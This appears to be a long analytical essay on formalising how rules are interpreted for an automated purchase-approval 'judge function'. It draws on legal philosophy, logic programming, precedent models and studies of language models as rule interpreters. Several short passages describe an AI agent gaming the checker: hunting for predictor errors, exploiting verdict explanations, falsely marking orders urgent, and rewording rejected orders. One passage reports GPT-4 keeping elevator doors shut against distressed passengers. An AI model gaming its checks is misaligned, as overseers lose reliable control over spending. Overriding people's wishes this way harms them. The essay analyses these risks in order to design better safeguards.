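Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, give a definition that needs no brain model. QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. A computer holds a file containing a question, and later a person saves a file containing an answer. QACI defines the answer to any other question as what the second file would have contained if the first had contained that question instead.

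Suppose that on Monday a finance manager receives a file describing an order for paper, and on Tuesday she saves her verdict. The QACI verdict on the trial subscription is what she would have saved on Tuesday if Monday's file had described the trial instead. This follows Aristotle's wording closely, because she was actually present and only the case is different.

Most of the mathematics is about finding the files. Leake and Persson start from a mathematical description of every possible universe and consider pairs of programs. One program splits a world's state into the file and everything else, and the other rebuilds the world with a different file of the same length. The definition gives more weight to simple, fast pairs. It then searches the altered world's future for the answer file, which it identifies by a digital signature. The system also receives large files of observations to help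 it locate itself.

In the full proposal, the altered question is how to score actions well. The person replies with a mathematical expression that scores each possible action, and the AI system looks for a high-scoring action. The expression can include further questions to be answered by the same procedure, so a single day's work could extend into a much longer deliberation.

Picking out the right thing in a mathematical universe is difficult. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warns about definitions that identify a person as the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour. If the laws of physics are simple, that program may describe the whole universe without isolating her. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges a related problem with extracting files. In most other worlds, the extraction would return "garbage", and the hope, which nobody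 has shown to be justified, is that the successful cases outweigh the noise.

*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, from the organisation where Leake and Persson developed QACI, argues that files causally connected to a person are an easier target than a physical concept such as a diamond. Targeting such files gives that person the power to implement her own values. The organisation accepts this drawback, but people with different values may not.

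### Defining a verdict without computing it

J has to be a program that halts and returns True or False before the order goes out. Neither definition provides such a program, because QACI weighs unlimited numbers of programs and worlds, and Christiano's simulated person has more computing power than anyone will ever own. Both define J*, which J then has to estimate.

Christiano answers that a system can have good reasons for beliefs about a result it can't compute. For example, a capable system could conclude that the simulated person would oppose torture, because people can work this out themselves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied with a thought experiment that replaces the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which it is practically impossible to recover the original data, and adds an instruction to recover the scans by exhaustive search.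 The definition still specifies the same goal, but a system that has only the definition can no longer work out that torture conflicts with that goal.

A correct definition doesn't guarantee that a system can learn anything from it. Christiano hoped that the system would also look at the world and realise it could watch people or ask them. That may well work, but the useful evidence then comes from ordinary observation, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating preferences from mistakes.

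The comparison with primes also makes the problem look easier than it is. Nobody can count the primes below 2^(2^100), but the prime number theorem lets us estimate very accurately that about one number in 9 × 10^29 in that range is prime. We have no comparable theorem for estimating what a finance manager would conclude after a century of thought.

In practice, a company that can reach the manager can send her the real order for $5, so it doesn't need a counterfactual. It needs a prediction when orders arrive too fast or she is asleep, and it can later check a sample of the predictions against her actual answers. This check measures how well the program predicts her quick replies about familiar orders, but not how well it predicts her judgment after long reflection or about orders unlike any in the sample.

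Any predictor will also wrongly accept some orders, and an agent that searches for cheap orders will tend to find those mistakes, however carefully someone defines J*.

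## Formalising gap-filling as reasoning from exceptions and precedents

Lawyers often settle an unforeseen case by looking for an exception to the rule or comparing the case with earlier ones, without asking what the legislature would have wanted. Computer scientists have written programs that do both, and the logic is simple enough to apply to a purchase order by hand. But the programs still depend on words like "price" and "signed", and legal philosophers have long argued about what determines a word's meaning in a case the rule's drafters didn't consider.

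### A truck in the park

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that people can use rules to communicate only if general words have a core of settled meaning. These words also have a "penumbra" of debatable cases that they neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude. Philosophers call this "open texture".

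Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with another example. Some residents want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others think it would be an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but on a pedestal it makes no noise and can't run anyone over.

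As Fuller understands Hart, the meaning of a rule's words settles core cases, and a judge considers the rule's purpose only in the penumbra. Fuller thinks purpose matters in every case. On his view, an ordinary car seems like an easy case because the rule must exclude it whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there.

Fuller also imagines a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thinks not. A judge function that detected sleep would decide both cases wrongly. Fuller suggests reading "sleep" as something like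 spreading oneself out to spend the night. A programmer could write a test for that, but only after somebody had thought of these two cases.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, says the debate is, at one level, about the relative importance of language and purpose. Tamanaha (2008), in the blog post *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw "what looks like a strong consensus on Hart's side" among legal theorists. Hart's account of the core also describes how ordinary code works, since J can compare a price with $500 without knowing why the limit exists. But code has no penumbra, so park gate software that reads a field called `type` will treat the memorial truck as a vehicle if somebody entered "vehicle" there.

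Alchourrón and Bulygin give a third answer, which Ruiz Manero's *Algumas Concepções de Direito e suas Lacunas* explains with an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In the example, the law makes sacrilegious contracts void, and Tim and Tom sign a contract on a Sunday. If ordinary usage doesn't settle whether their contract is sacrilegious, the judge has to stipulate a meaning, and on this view either choice is equally justified in law. A programmer also stipulates a meaning when deciding what "price" refers to.

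### Exceptions in the British Nationality Act

A defeasible rule holds unless an exception applies. In ordinary logic, new information can never overturn a valid conclusion, so if all orders under $500 are acceptable and this order costs $40, it is acceptable whatever else we learn about it. If the rule is defeasible, we may have to withdraw that conclusion when we learn that the order contains explosives.

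Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, tested how far a computer could apply rules of this kind. They translated much of the 1981 Act into logical rules of the form "A if B and C", which the programming language Prolog can run. For example, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. One student translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The team estimated that the complete Act needed about 500 rules.

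Some of the Act's conditions are vague, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program left them undefined, assumed they were met, and attached them to its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." If it lacked an ordinary fact, such as Peter's date of birth, it prompted the user for it. J can do neither when it has to return True or False, so its programmer must replace "good character" with a test or leave it out.

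The program handled exceptions with negation as failure, treating "not Q" as true whenever every way of showing Q failed. This is often reasonable, because we normally assume that a person doesn't fall under an exception if nobody can show that they do. Negation as failure depends on a closed-world assumption, which is that anything not known to be true is false.

That assumption produced the wrong result for abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so negation as failure leads it to conclude that the baby has none. It then treats the contrary as shown and fails to grant citizenship, which is the opposite of what the drafters wanted.

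Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule so that the presumption about parents fails only if both parents are known and neither qualifies. They had to rely on the program's user to say whether a known parent lacked citizenship, because the Act was too large for them to write out every way a parent could lack it.

The work also exposed a case for which the Act had no provision. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the reason for treating the baby as a citizen disappears, and the program withdraws its conclusion. Sergot and colleagues thought that the Act's drafters hadn't anticipated this case.

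### A purchasing rule with an exception

Suppose the finance department has learned about the one-dollar trial subscription and adds an exception to its first rule. In a simplified version of Prolog's style, the result might be:

```text
accept(order) if approved_supplier(order)
             and price_at_most_500(order)
             and not exception(order)

exception(order) if renews_above_500(order)
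                and not signed(order)
```

If the records show the $900 renewal and no signature, the program can prove that the exception applies, so this rule no longer accepts the trial. If a manager has signed, the exception fails and the program accepts the trial. But if the records don't include the supplier's terms, the program can't prove that the subscription renews, so the exception fails again and the program accepts an unsigned trial because information is missing.

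The department could reverse the burden of proof by replacing the exception with a requirement that the records show either that the order has a signature or that it doesn't renew above $500. This would block the trial if its terms were missing, but it would also block a box of paper if nobody had recorded that paper doesn't renew. Where the department puts "not" in the rule therefore sets the default for missing facts, which can differ from the default for missing rules.

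Now suppose another approved supplier offers a $1 trial that never renews, but its terms allow it to sell the company's customer list. The program finds only the exception about renewals, which doesn't apply, and accepts the order. Negation as failure applies only the exceptions that people have written, so it can't supply one about customer data, even if the terms are in the records.

Courts sometimes recognise an exception that nobody wrote. In the American case *Riggs v. Palmer*, a man who murdered his grandfather claimed the inheritance. The inheritance rules didn't treat the murder as relevant, but the judges did. Ruiz Manero reads Alchourrón and Bulygin as saying that this is a wrong case, like the German abortion case of 1927, and that the judges departed from the law. He objects that jurists take rules to have implicit exceptions that nobody can fully anticipate, and believe they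 are applying the law when they recognise one. Either way, an implicit exception has no effect on a Prolog program until somebody makes it explicit.

Exceptions can also conflict, so systems of defeasible rules often include priorities. A common principle is that the more specific rule wins, but Ruiz Manero gives an example in which this doesn't help. One rule requires public officials to give a criminal judge any document the judge requests, and another forbids them to give secret documents to anyone. The first rule is more specific about the recipient and the second about the document. The purchasing rules have the same problem with the $9,000 defibrillators. The first-aid rule is more specific about the goods, and the rules that reject the order are more specific about the supplier, the price and the signature, so somebody has to decide which rule takes priority.

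### How a past decision constrains a new one

Courts in common-law countries also rely on precedents, which are earlier decisions that later courts have to respect. The philosopher John Horty's reason model is an exact account of this. It describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A judge who decides a case also gives a reason, which is one or more of the factors that favour the winning side. The decision ranks that reason above all the opposing factors in the case, taken together.

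Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, write a decided case as c = (s, X, x), where s is the set of factors present, X is the reason and x is the outcome. Let Y be any set of factors that favour x, and Y′ any set that favour the opposite outcome. The case ranks Y above Y′ if

X ⊆ Y and Y′ ⊆ s.

In words, Y must include the judge's whole reason, and every factor in Y′ must have been present in the case. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks Y above Y′ and also Y′ above Y. A new decision respects precedent if adding it keeps the collection consistent.

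Suppose the finance department uses four factors to judge an order. A manager's signature and an urgent need favour accepting it, while an unapproved supplier and a price above $500 count against it. The written rules leave three kinds of signed order unsettled, and a senior manager has decided two of them.

| Signed order | Factors against | Decision | Reason | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
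| $600 chair | high price | accept | signature | signature above high price |
| $5,000 laptop | unapproved supplier, high price | reject | unapproved supplier | unapproved supplier above signature |

The next order is for a $30 cable from an unapproved supplier, with a signature and no urgent need. The signature is the only reason to accept it, and accepting would rank the signature above the unapproved supplier. The laptop decision ranked them the other way round, so J must reject the cable to stay consistent with the precedents.

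The two decisions settle all three silent rows of the original table. Eight functions fit the written rules, but only "return A and (P or M)" also fits the precedents.

If the company needs the same cable urgently, the precedents leave the case open. J can accept it by ranking the signature and the urgent need together above the unapproved supplier. No earlier decision contradicts that ranking, since the laptop wasn't urgent. J can also reject it consistently by ranking the unapproved supplier above the two combined. Whichever verdict the department chooses becomes a new precedent.

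The manager's stated reason matters as much as the verdict. If she had rejected the laptop because of its supplier and its price together, she would have ranked only that combination above a signature. The ordinary $30 cable isn't expensive, so its case would be undecided. Under an older account, the result model, all the factors on the winning side always count as the reason, so the cable would be undecided whatever reason she gave. A company that logs only verdicts can't use the stronger model, but adding one line for the reason would take little effort.

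Liu and colleagues use an example from trade-secret law. A court has ruled against a defendant for getting a secret by deceiving the plaintiff, even though the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. If a later defendant also used deception, and the only factor in the defendant's favour is that the information was available elsewhere, the court must again rule for the plaintiff. If the defendant instead bribed an employee and the product was easy to reverse-engineer, the court may decide either way, because no court has yet weighed bribery against easy reverse-engineering.

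Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* shows that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. It argues that courts are best thought of as gradually building a shared ordering of reasons, rather than as writing rules that later courts amend. This account suits a finance department, because a manager can decide about one chair without drafting a clause for all furniture.

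### Precedents as a classifier

Liu and colleagues show that such a collection of precedents can be treated as a classifier. Its inputs are Boolean, since each factor is either present or absent. Its output is 1 if one side wins, 0 if the other does, and "?" if either outcome would be consistent. J could therefore return True for 1, False for 0 and Refer for "?".

The classifier must cover every combination of factors and respect a fortiori reasoning, which means that a stronger case for the same side gets the same result. If the classifier accepts an order, it must also accept any order that has at least the same factors in favour and no additional ones against. The same applies in reverse to rejections. Liu and colleagues prove that a collection of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier satisfies both conditions and agrees with all the precedents.

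Their proof also shows how to build such a program. For a new order, the program looks for a precedent whose reason is present in the order and whose opposing factors include all of the order's opposing factors. If it finds one, it returns that precedent's verdict. Otherwise it returns "?".

The four purchasing factors give 16 combinations. The chair and the laptop settle four each, which leaves eight open. The department's written rules settle six of those eight, mostly because they cover every unsigned order. The remaining two combinations are urgent, signed orders from unapproved suppliers, one above $500 and the other below.

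A realistic list of factors would leave many more cases open. With ten factors on each side, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. A precedent with a one-factor reason and three opposing factors settles 2^9 × 2^3 = 4,096 of them, or about 0.4%. The trained classifiers discussed earlier would give a verdict on all the others, even if the authors had never ranked the factors involved. Under the reason model, the department sends those cases to a person, which is more cautious but takes up reviewers' time.

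Liu and colleagues also use the classifier to explain verdicts. One kind of explanation is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the result. For the $30 cable, these are that the supplier is unapproved and the order isn't urgent. Another is a smallest change that would alter the result, such as making the order urgent. Either would help an employee decide whether to appeal, but an AI agent could use the same information to get its next order past J.

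Real decisions are often inconsistent, especially when several managers make them. Suppose a second manager rejects a signed $550 desk from an approved supplier because of its price. This ranks a high price above a signature, the reverse of the chair decision. The precedents now force J both to accept and to reject a signed $700 printer from an approved supplier. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes the same problem with three court cases, in which two conflicting precedents require opposite outcomes in the third. If the program stops at the first precedent that applies, its decision on the printer depends on the order of the precedents in the file.

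In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto studies Horty's suggestion for a more general reason model, which doesn't require existing decisions to be consistent, and argues that it behaves sensibly. For a finance department, it would usually be better to show the two managers their conflicting decisions and ask them to agree.

### Comparing the rules with the values behind them

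The Prolog exception and the reason model both take existing rules or decisions as given. If the first rule accepts the trial subscription, neither method compares that result with the rule's purpose. *Value assessment and revision in legal interpretation* (Maranhão and Sartor, 2019) aims to formalise this comparison. It treats interpretation as revising a theory about the rules in force, and combines three kinds of rule with a method of balancing values. Conceptual rules classify facts, deontological rules attach requirements or permissions to them, and axiological rules connect them with values.

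In a purchasing version, a conceptual rule might count the amount due today as the price. The deontological rule accepts cheap orders from approved suppliers, and the axiological rules estimate how an order affects control over spending and speed. Suppose control has a weight of 5 and speed a weight of 1. The unsigned trial scores −2 for control because of its renewal, and +3 for speed because the employee gets the software today. Its total is

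5 × (−2) + 1 × 3 = −7.

The purchasing rule accepts the order, but the balance of values is against it. Because the approach evaluates language and purpose separately, a program that computed both results could detect the disagreement and flag the trial as a possible wrong case. The memorial truck fits the same pattern, because the word "vehicle" excludes it even though it threatens neither quiet nor safety.

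The department could resolve the conflict in at least two ways. It could change the conceptual rule so that "price" means everything the company commits to pay, or it could keep the old meaning and add an exception for any single later payment above $500. Both revisions rule out the unsigned trial, but they give different results for a two-year phone contract at $40 a month from an approved supplier. The contract would need a signature under the new definition because the total is $960, but not under the exception, because no single payment is above $500.

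The result also depends on the scores and weights. With a weight of 1 for control, the trial's total would be +1 and the program wouldn't flag it. People often find it easier to compare two orders than to assign numbers to their values. A list of two values also leaves out fairness, privacy and many others. The program must also know about the renewal, or it will find no conflict.

### Whether interpretation can end

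A sceptic might object that rules of interpretation can't close gaps because they need interpretation too. Suppose the department adds a rule that "price" means the company's total commitment. Somebody then asks what the company has committed to if it can cancel the trial at any time. The department could add another rule that counts whatever the company would owe in the first year if nobody cancelled. But that leaves open whether "owe" includes a charge the supplier has promised to refund, and a rule to settle that would seem to need interpretation as well.

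A program does stop. Sergot and colleagues' program replaced each defined concept with simpler ones until it reached concepts the Act doesn't define, then got an answer from stored data or the user. J stops when it reads a number from the order. So the objection doesn't show that a computer can't carry out an interpretation.

But any program that halts ends the regress, whatever interpretation it encodes. A version of J that reads today's charge and one that reads the first year's cost both halt, but they return different verdicts on the trial. Halting shows only that the code reached a verdict, and whether that verdict is correct depends on J*.

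Sergot and colleagues compare their translation of the Act to a set of mathematical axioms. One can rigorously prove theorems from axioms, but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". They revised their rules by trial and error as later sections of the Act showed that earlier translations were incomplete. For instance, they first recorded who someone's parents were, but later had to record who they were on a particular date, because a child could become legitimate when the parents married.

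People end the regress in much the same way. An employee who reads "price" usually acts on it without consulting a rule about the word. She can also notice that a case is odd and reconsider what the word means, whereas J does this only if programmed to. The regress is therefore a weak objection to automating interpretation, but it is a good reason to keep testing the automated interpretations against the authors' verdicts.

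### Choosing the factors

The precedents forced J to reject the $30 cable because the department had listed a high price as a factor against an order but hadn't listed a low price as a factor in favour. If it had, and the managers had made the same decisions, the cable would have two factors in its favour, the signature and the low price. The expensive laptop had only the signature, so the laptop decision would no longer force a rejection.

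Each factor also always favours the same outcome. An urgent need favours accepting an order, so making an accepted order urgent can never cause J to reject it. But people who impersonate executives to get money often insist that the payment is urgent, and in those orders urgency should make a reviewer more suspicious. An AI agent that fills in the urgency field itself could also move the cable from "reject" to "refer" by marking it urgent. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to learn from past cases which outcome each factor favours and how factors interact.

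A missing factor causes the same problem here as it did for novelty detectors. Suppose a low price is now on the list, and the department once accepted a $1 pencil for that reason. Without a factor for automatic renewal, that precedent forces J to accept the trial subscription too. If the department adds renewal as a factor against an order, the precedent no longer settles the case, because the pencil didn't renew, so J returns "?" and a manager sees the order. The model handles renewal correctly once it is listed, but somebody has to read the supplier's terms and realise that it belongs there.

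## Language models as interpreters of written rules

A program that reasons from precedents can't take automatic renewal into account until somebody lists it as a factor. A language model can read the supplier's terms and the purchasing policy in ordinary English, so the finance department could leave the whole question to it. J would then be a short program that puts the written rule, the request and the proposed order into a prompt, asks the model whether the order complies, and returns True if the model answers yes.

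### A judge function with a model inside it

This J is computable, and it always halts if the program limits the length of the model's answer. It could therefore serve in the filter that Melo and colleagues recommend, as long as the programmer makes J accept "send no order" without consulting the model. Otherwise, the model might reject every option, including that one.

J also needs a default for replies it can't read. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked several models to rate whether characters in short stories had broken a rule. They discarded 4,750 of a possible 30,560 ratings by GPT-5 Mini because they couldn't find a valid answer. Some of their prompts deliberately left out instructions about the format. A purchasing program would include those instructions, so a company should expect a much lower rate of unreadable replies.

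This J is useful because it can respond to things no rule lists. If the prompt contains the whole order, a good model will probably detect that the projector costs 450 dinars, not $450, and that the one-dollar trial subscription renews at $900 a month. But if the prompt contains only a price field, the model has no more information than the hand-written code.

Whether this amounts to formalising interpretation depends on the standard. The easiest standard requires only that a program return a verdict in every case, and a program that always returns "True" meets it. A more demanding standard requires the verdicts to match those of competent people who read the same rule. Courts aim for a still harder standard, under which people can predict the verdicts and justify them from the rule. Horty's reason model does well by this last standard, because anyone can check by hand that the laptop decision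 forces J to reject the $30 cable. The only complete derivation of a language model's verdict is billions of arithmetic operations, which nobody can check against the purchasing policy.

### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such judges agree. The study was motivated by Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles. In one stage, a language model decides which of two responses better follows a principle, and another model is then trained on its preferences. If a principle has several reasonable readings, the training depends on which one the judge adopts.

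He and colleagues measure ambiguity by the disagreement among reasonable interpreters. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who return the verdict y in a particular case, the disagreement is the entropy

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

When the only verdicts are yes and no, D is 0 if all the interpreters agree and 1 if they split evenly. With five interpreters, D is 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

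Their five judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." They drew a test set of 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and had the judges apply all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations from that set.

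For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, which concern recognising a right to equality and showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

This is a strict test, since one dissent out of five breaks the consensus. If each judge independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time, the panel would disagree in half of the cases. The judges also had to answer yes or no even when a rule had little to do with the conversation. If somebody asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula, for example, it's hard to say whether the formula in the reply shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. He et al. point out that constitutional methods don't explicitly check whether a rule applies. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from cases where the rule is silent, because the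 judges had no verdict like XACML's NotApplicable.

### Telling the judges how to read

Lawyers limit disagreement partly by agreeing on methods of interpretation. For the judges' prompts, He and colleagues wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on American methods of reading statutes. "Narrow" follows the text closely, and "Broad" follows its purpose. The other ten adapt more specific canons, including the omitted-case canon, under which a judge does not supply what the text leaves out.

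When the prompt gave no strategy for interpreting the rules, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, although most leaned narrow on some rules, such as the one against offending non-Western cultural traditions. So when a prompt doesn't mention interpretation, how broadly a model reads a rule depends on habits it acquired in training.

A broad reading of a rule isn't necessarily humane. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 kept the doors shut to protect them, even after the researchers told it that 16 hours had passed and one passenger was crying.

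He and colleagues tested the strategies on only the five rules that had divided the panel most, this time using all 5,000 conversations. For each rule, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when the prompt gave no strategy. But no strategy worked for every rule. Most helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only one removed more disagreement than it created for the rule about humanity's benefit. These five rules had the most disagreement to remove, so the strategies would probably help less with a typical rule.

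### Rewriting a rule until the judges agree

He and colleagues also tried changing the rules. They used a different set of five rules and only one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, which they prompted with each of the 12 strategies to simulate 12 interpreters. They used a smaller model to generate new wordings. In one version of the method, they trained this smaller model with rewards for reducing disagreement and for staying close to the original text.

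For each of the five rules, the best revision reduced the average entropy on the 5,000 conversations to below 0.1, from between 0.27 and 0.41. For example, changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced the entropy from 0.413 to 0.033.

Another rule originally required each response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revision forbids responses to "promote or condone" them, and the entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions found no substantial change in meaning. But a bread recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it breaks the original rule if read literally, and it clearly satisfies the revision. Changing the duty into a prohibition resolves thousands of irrelevant conversations by counting them as compliant, much as default-permit would. Anthropic probably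 wanted that result here, but the entropy would have fallen just as far if it hadn't.

Other revisions changed the meaning completely. A second method, which used only prompting, turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which the human reviewers rejected.

He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments need not match the rulemaker's intent. If a rule said that every order complies, judgments under it would all agree and their entropy would be zero, whatever the rulemaker intended. Agreement among a panel of models doesn't show that they are right either. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and a company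 that refers orders to a person when the judges disagree will never refer the ones they get wrong. Models that learned from similar text will presumably share some mistakes. Two of the five judges also belong to the Qwen family and two to the Gemma family.

### How people weigh a rule's text and purpose

Checking a model's verdicts against those of competent people requires knowing what people decide. Hart and Fuller argued about this using invented examples, and psychologists have since asked members of the public to judge such examples.

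In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) told 272 volunteers about a restaurant that bans dogs because one had disturbed the customers. Of the volunteers, 96% thought a customer with a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 90% thought the same of a customer with a quiet dog in her purse. Only 23% thought a customer with a cat broke the rule, while 48% thought a customer with a guide dog did.

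In their next study, the researchers asked 200 volunteers to judge four rules, including one that banned shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. They varied whether each visitor violated the rule's text, its purpose, both or neither.

| Visitor | What the visitor breaks | Share who found a violation (all four rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | text and purpose | 93% |
| New, clean shoes | text only | 62% |
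| Bare, muddy feet | purpose only | 22% |
| Bare, clean feet | neither | 4% |

People therefore gave more weight to the text but didn't ignore the purpose. The balance changed in a third study with 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates text messages under a law against sending them while driving. Each participant answered only one kind of question, so nobody was prompted to think about text and purpose together. Judgments about whether someone had broken the law correlated about as strongly with other participants' judgments of blame (0.61) as with other participants' judgments about whether he had violated the text (0.55).

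In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues found the preference for text in more than one country, across 15 field sites, though its strength varied a good deal. Legal experts were more inclined than other people to set aside their moral views of the act. In a game, giving two players who couldn't communicate a reason to match answers made them read rules more literally. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can still usually predict how others will read its words, which helps explain why a court might follow the text even when a better verdict is available.

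Disagreement among people limits how well a judge function can match their judgments. Since 48% of the volunteers thought the guide dog broke the rule and 52% didn't, any fixed verdict will match only about half of their answers. The question in the prompt also matters, because someone can believe both that the guide dog breaks the rule and that the restaurant should let it in. J*, the intended judgment, corresponds to the second belief, so if a finance department wants J*, its prompt should ask whether the department would want the order, not just whether the order complies with the rule.

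### The same cases put to models

Nunes and colleagues gave such cases to 115 people and four models: Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Half of the stories had been online for some time, so a model could have memorised them along with people's answers. The researchers wrote the other half to match the old stories, after the models' training data ended. In one new story, a customer brings a squawking parrot into a restaurant that forbids dogs.

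Both text and purpose influenced every model, in the new stories as well as the old ones. People gave slightly less weight to the text in the new stories, which the researchers hadn't expected. All four models did the same, which is hard to explain by memorised answers.

The August 2026 version of the paper adds newer models. Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash rated the stories under four system prompts (the general instructions a model receives before a question) and with the rating scale in both directions. The median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775. The ratings of five more recent models, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B, also depended on both the rule's text and its purpose. Longer reasoning changed most of these models' verdicts little, though it made Claude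 Sonnet 5 somewhat less literal.

These high correlations make the models look more reliable than they would be as judges. In half of the kinds of case, the rule's text and purpose support the same answer, and agreement on those cases can hide differences on the harder ones, where text and purpose conflict. An experiment about time pressure shows how large those differences can be. People read rules more literally when they have to wait before answering, so Nunes and colleagues told the models either that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. The instruction did not change how much time the models actually had.

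| Model | Instruction | Found a violation when only the text was broken | Found a violation when only the purpose was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 4 seconds | 54% | 46% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15 seconds | 70% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 seconds | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15 seconds | 98% | 24% |

Given the same instruction, Claude 3 Opus was far more literal than Gemini Pro 1.5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the instruction about time, as one would hope, but all four newer, smaller models responded to it in some way.

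The models also varied less than people did. On the seven-point scale, the ratings for a given story had an average standard deviation of 1.16 among people and less than 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match people's variation as closely as possible. A department that asks one model the same question many times will therefore tend to underestimate how much its staff would disagree.

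*Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It compares models' and people's answers to questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language, finds at best a moderate correlation, and concludes that this is too weak for decisions in court. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because the stories in the other experiments state the rule's purpose and make it fairly clear whether somebody has violated its wording. A purchasing policy may not state its purpose or make clear what would violate its wording.

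American judges have already consulted models about the ordinary meaning of words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and notes that this use assumes there is one correct answer for the model to find. That looks doubtful when people are split, as they were over the guide dog.

### Models and professional judges

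Professional judges might be the best people to compare with a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a language model to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and the materials varied in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

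In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. Federal judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant facts, and Posner and Saran could not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by changing its prompt. According to a newspaper column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, this difference could reflect the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. The experiment doesn't show which, because it measured what influences a verdict and had no independent standard for the right verdict.

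Indifference to sympathy is probably an advantage in purchasing, since a moving story shouldn't make it easier for an employee to get a $5,000 laptop. But the result comes from one older model, one case and a small group of 31 judges.

### When the answer or the explanation changes

A language model may give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes between two parties and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 who should win. They repeated identical questions with the temperature at zero, which should make answers as repeatable as possible. All three models still sometimes changed their answer about which party should win.

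This is consistent with the stable results of Nunes and colleagues, who averaged over hundreds of answers, because an average can stay the same while the verdict on a single hard case changes from one run to the next. The finance department, however, needs a verdict on one order. It could store each verdict and reuse it if the same order comes back. That would stop the agent from resubmitting an order until J accepts it, but the agent could still change a word and try again.

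People also want reasons for a verdict, but the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced it. Nunes and colleagues examined a small sample of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and found that it tended to discuss only the rule's text and seldom mentioned its purpose, although purpose clearly affected the verdicts. An employee who relied on such an explanation would misunderstand what J responds to.

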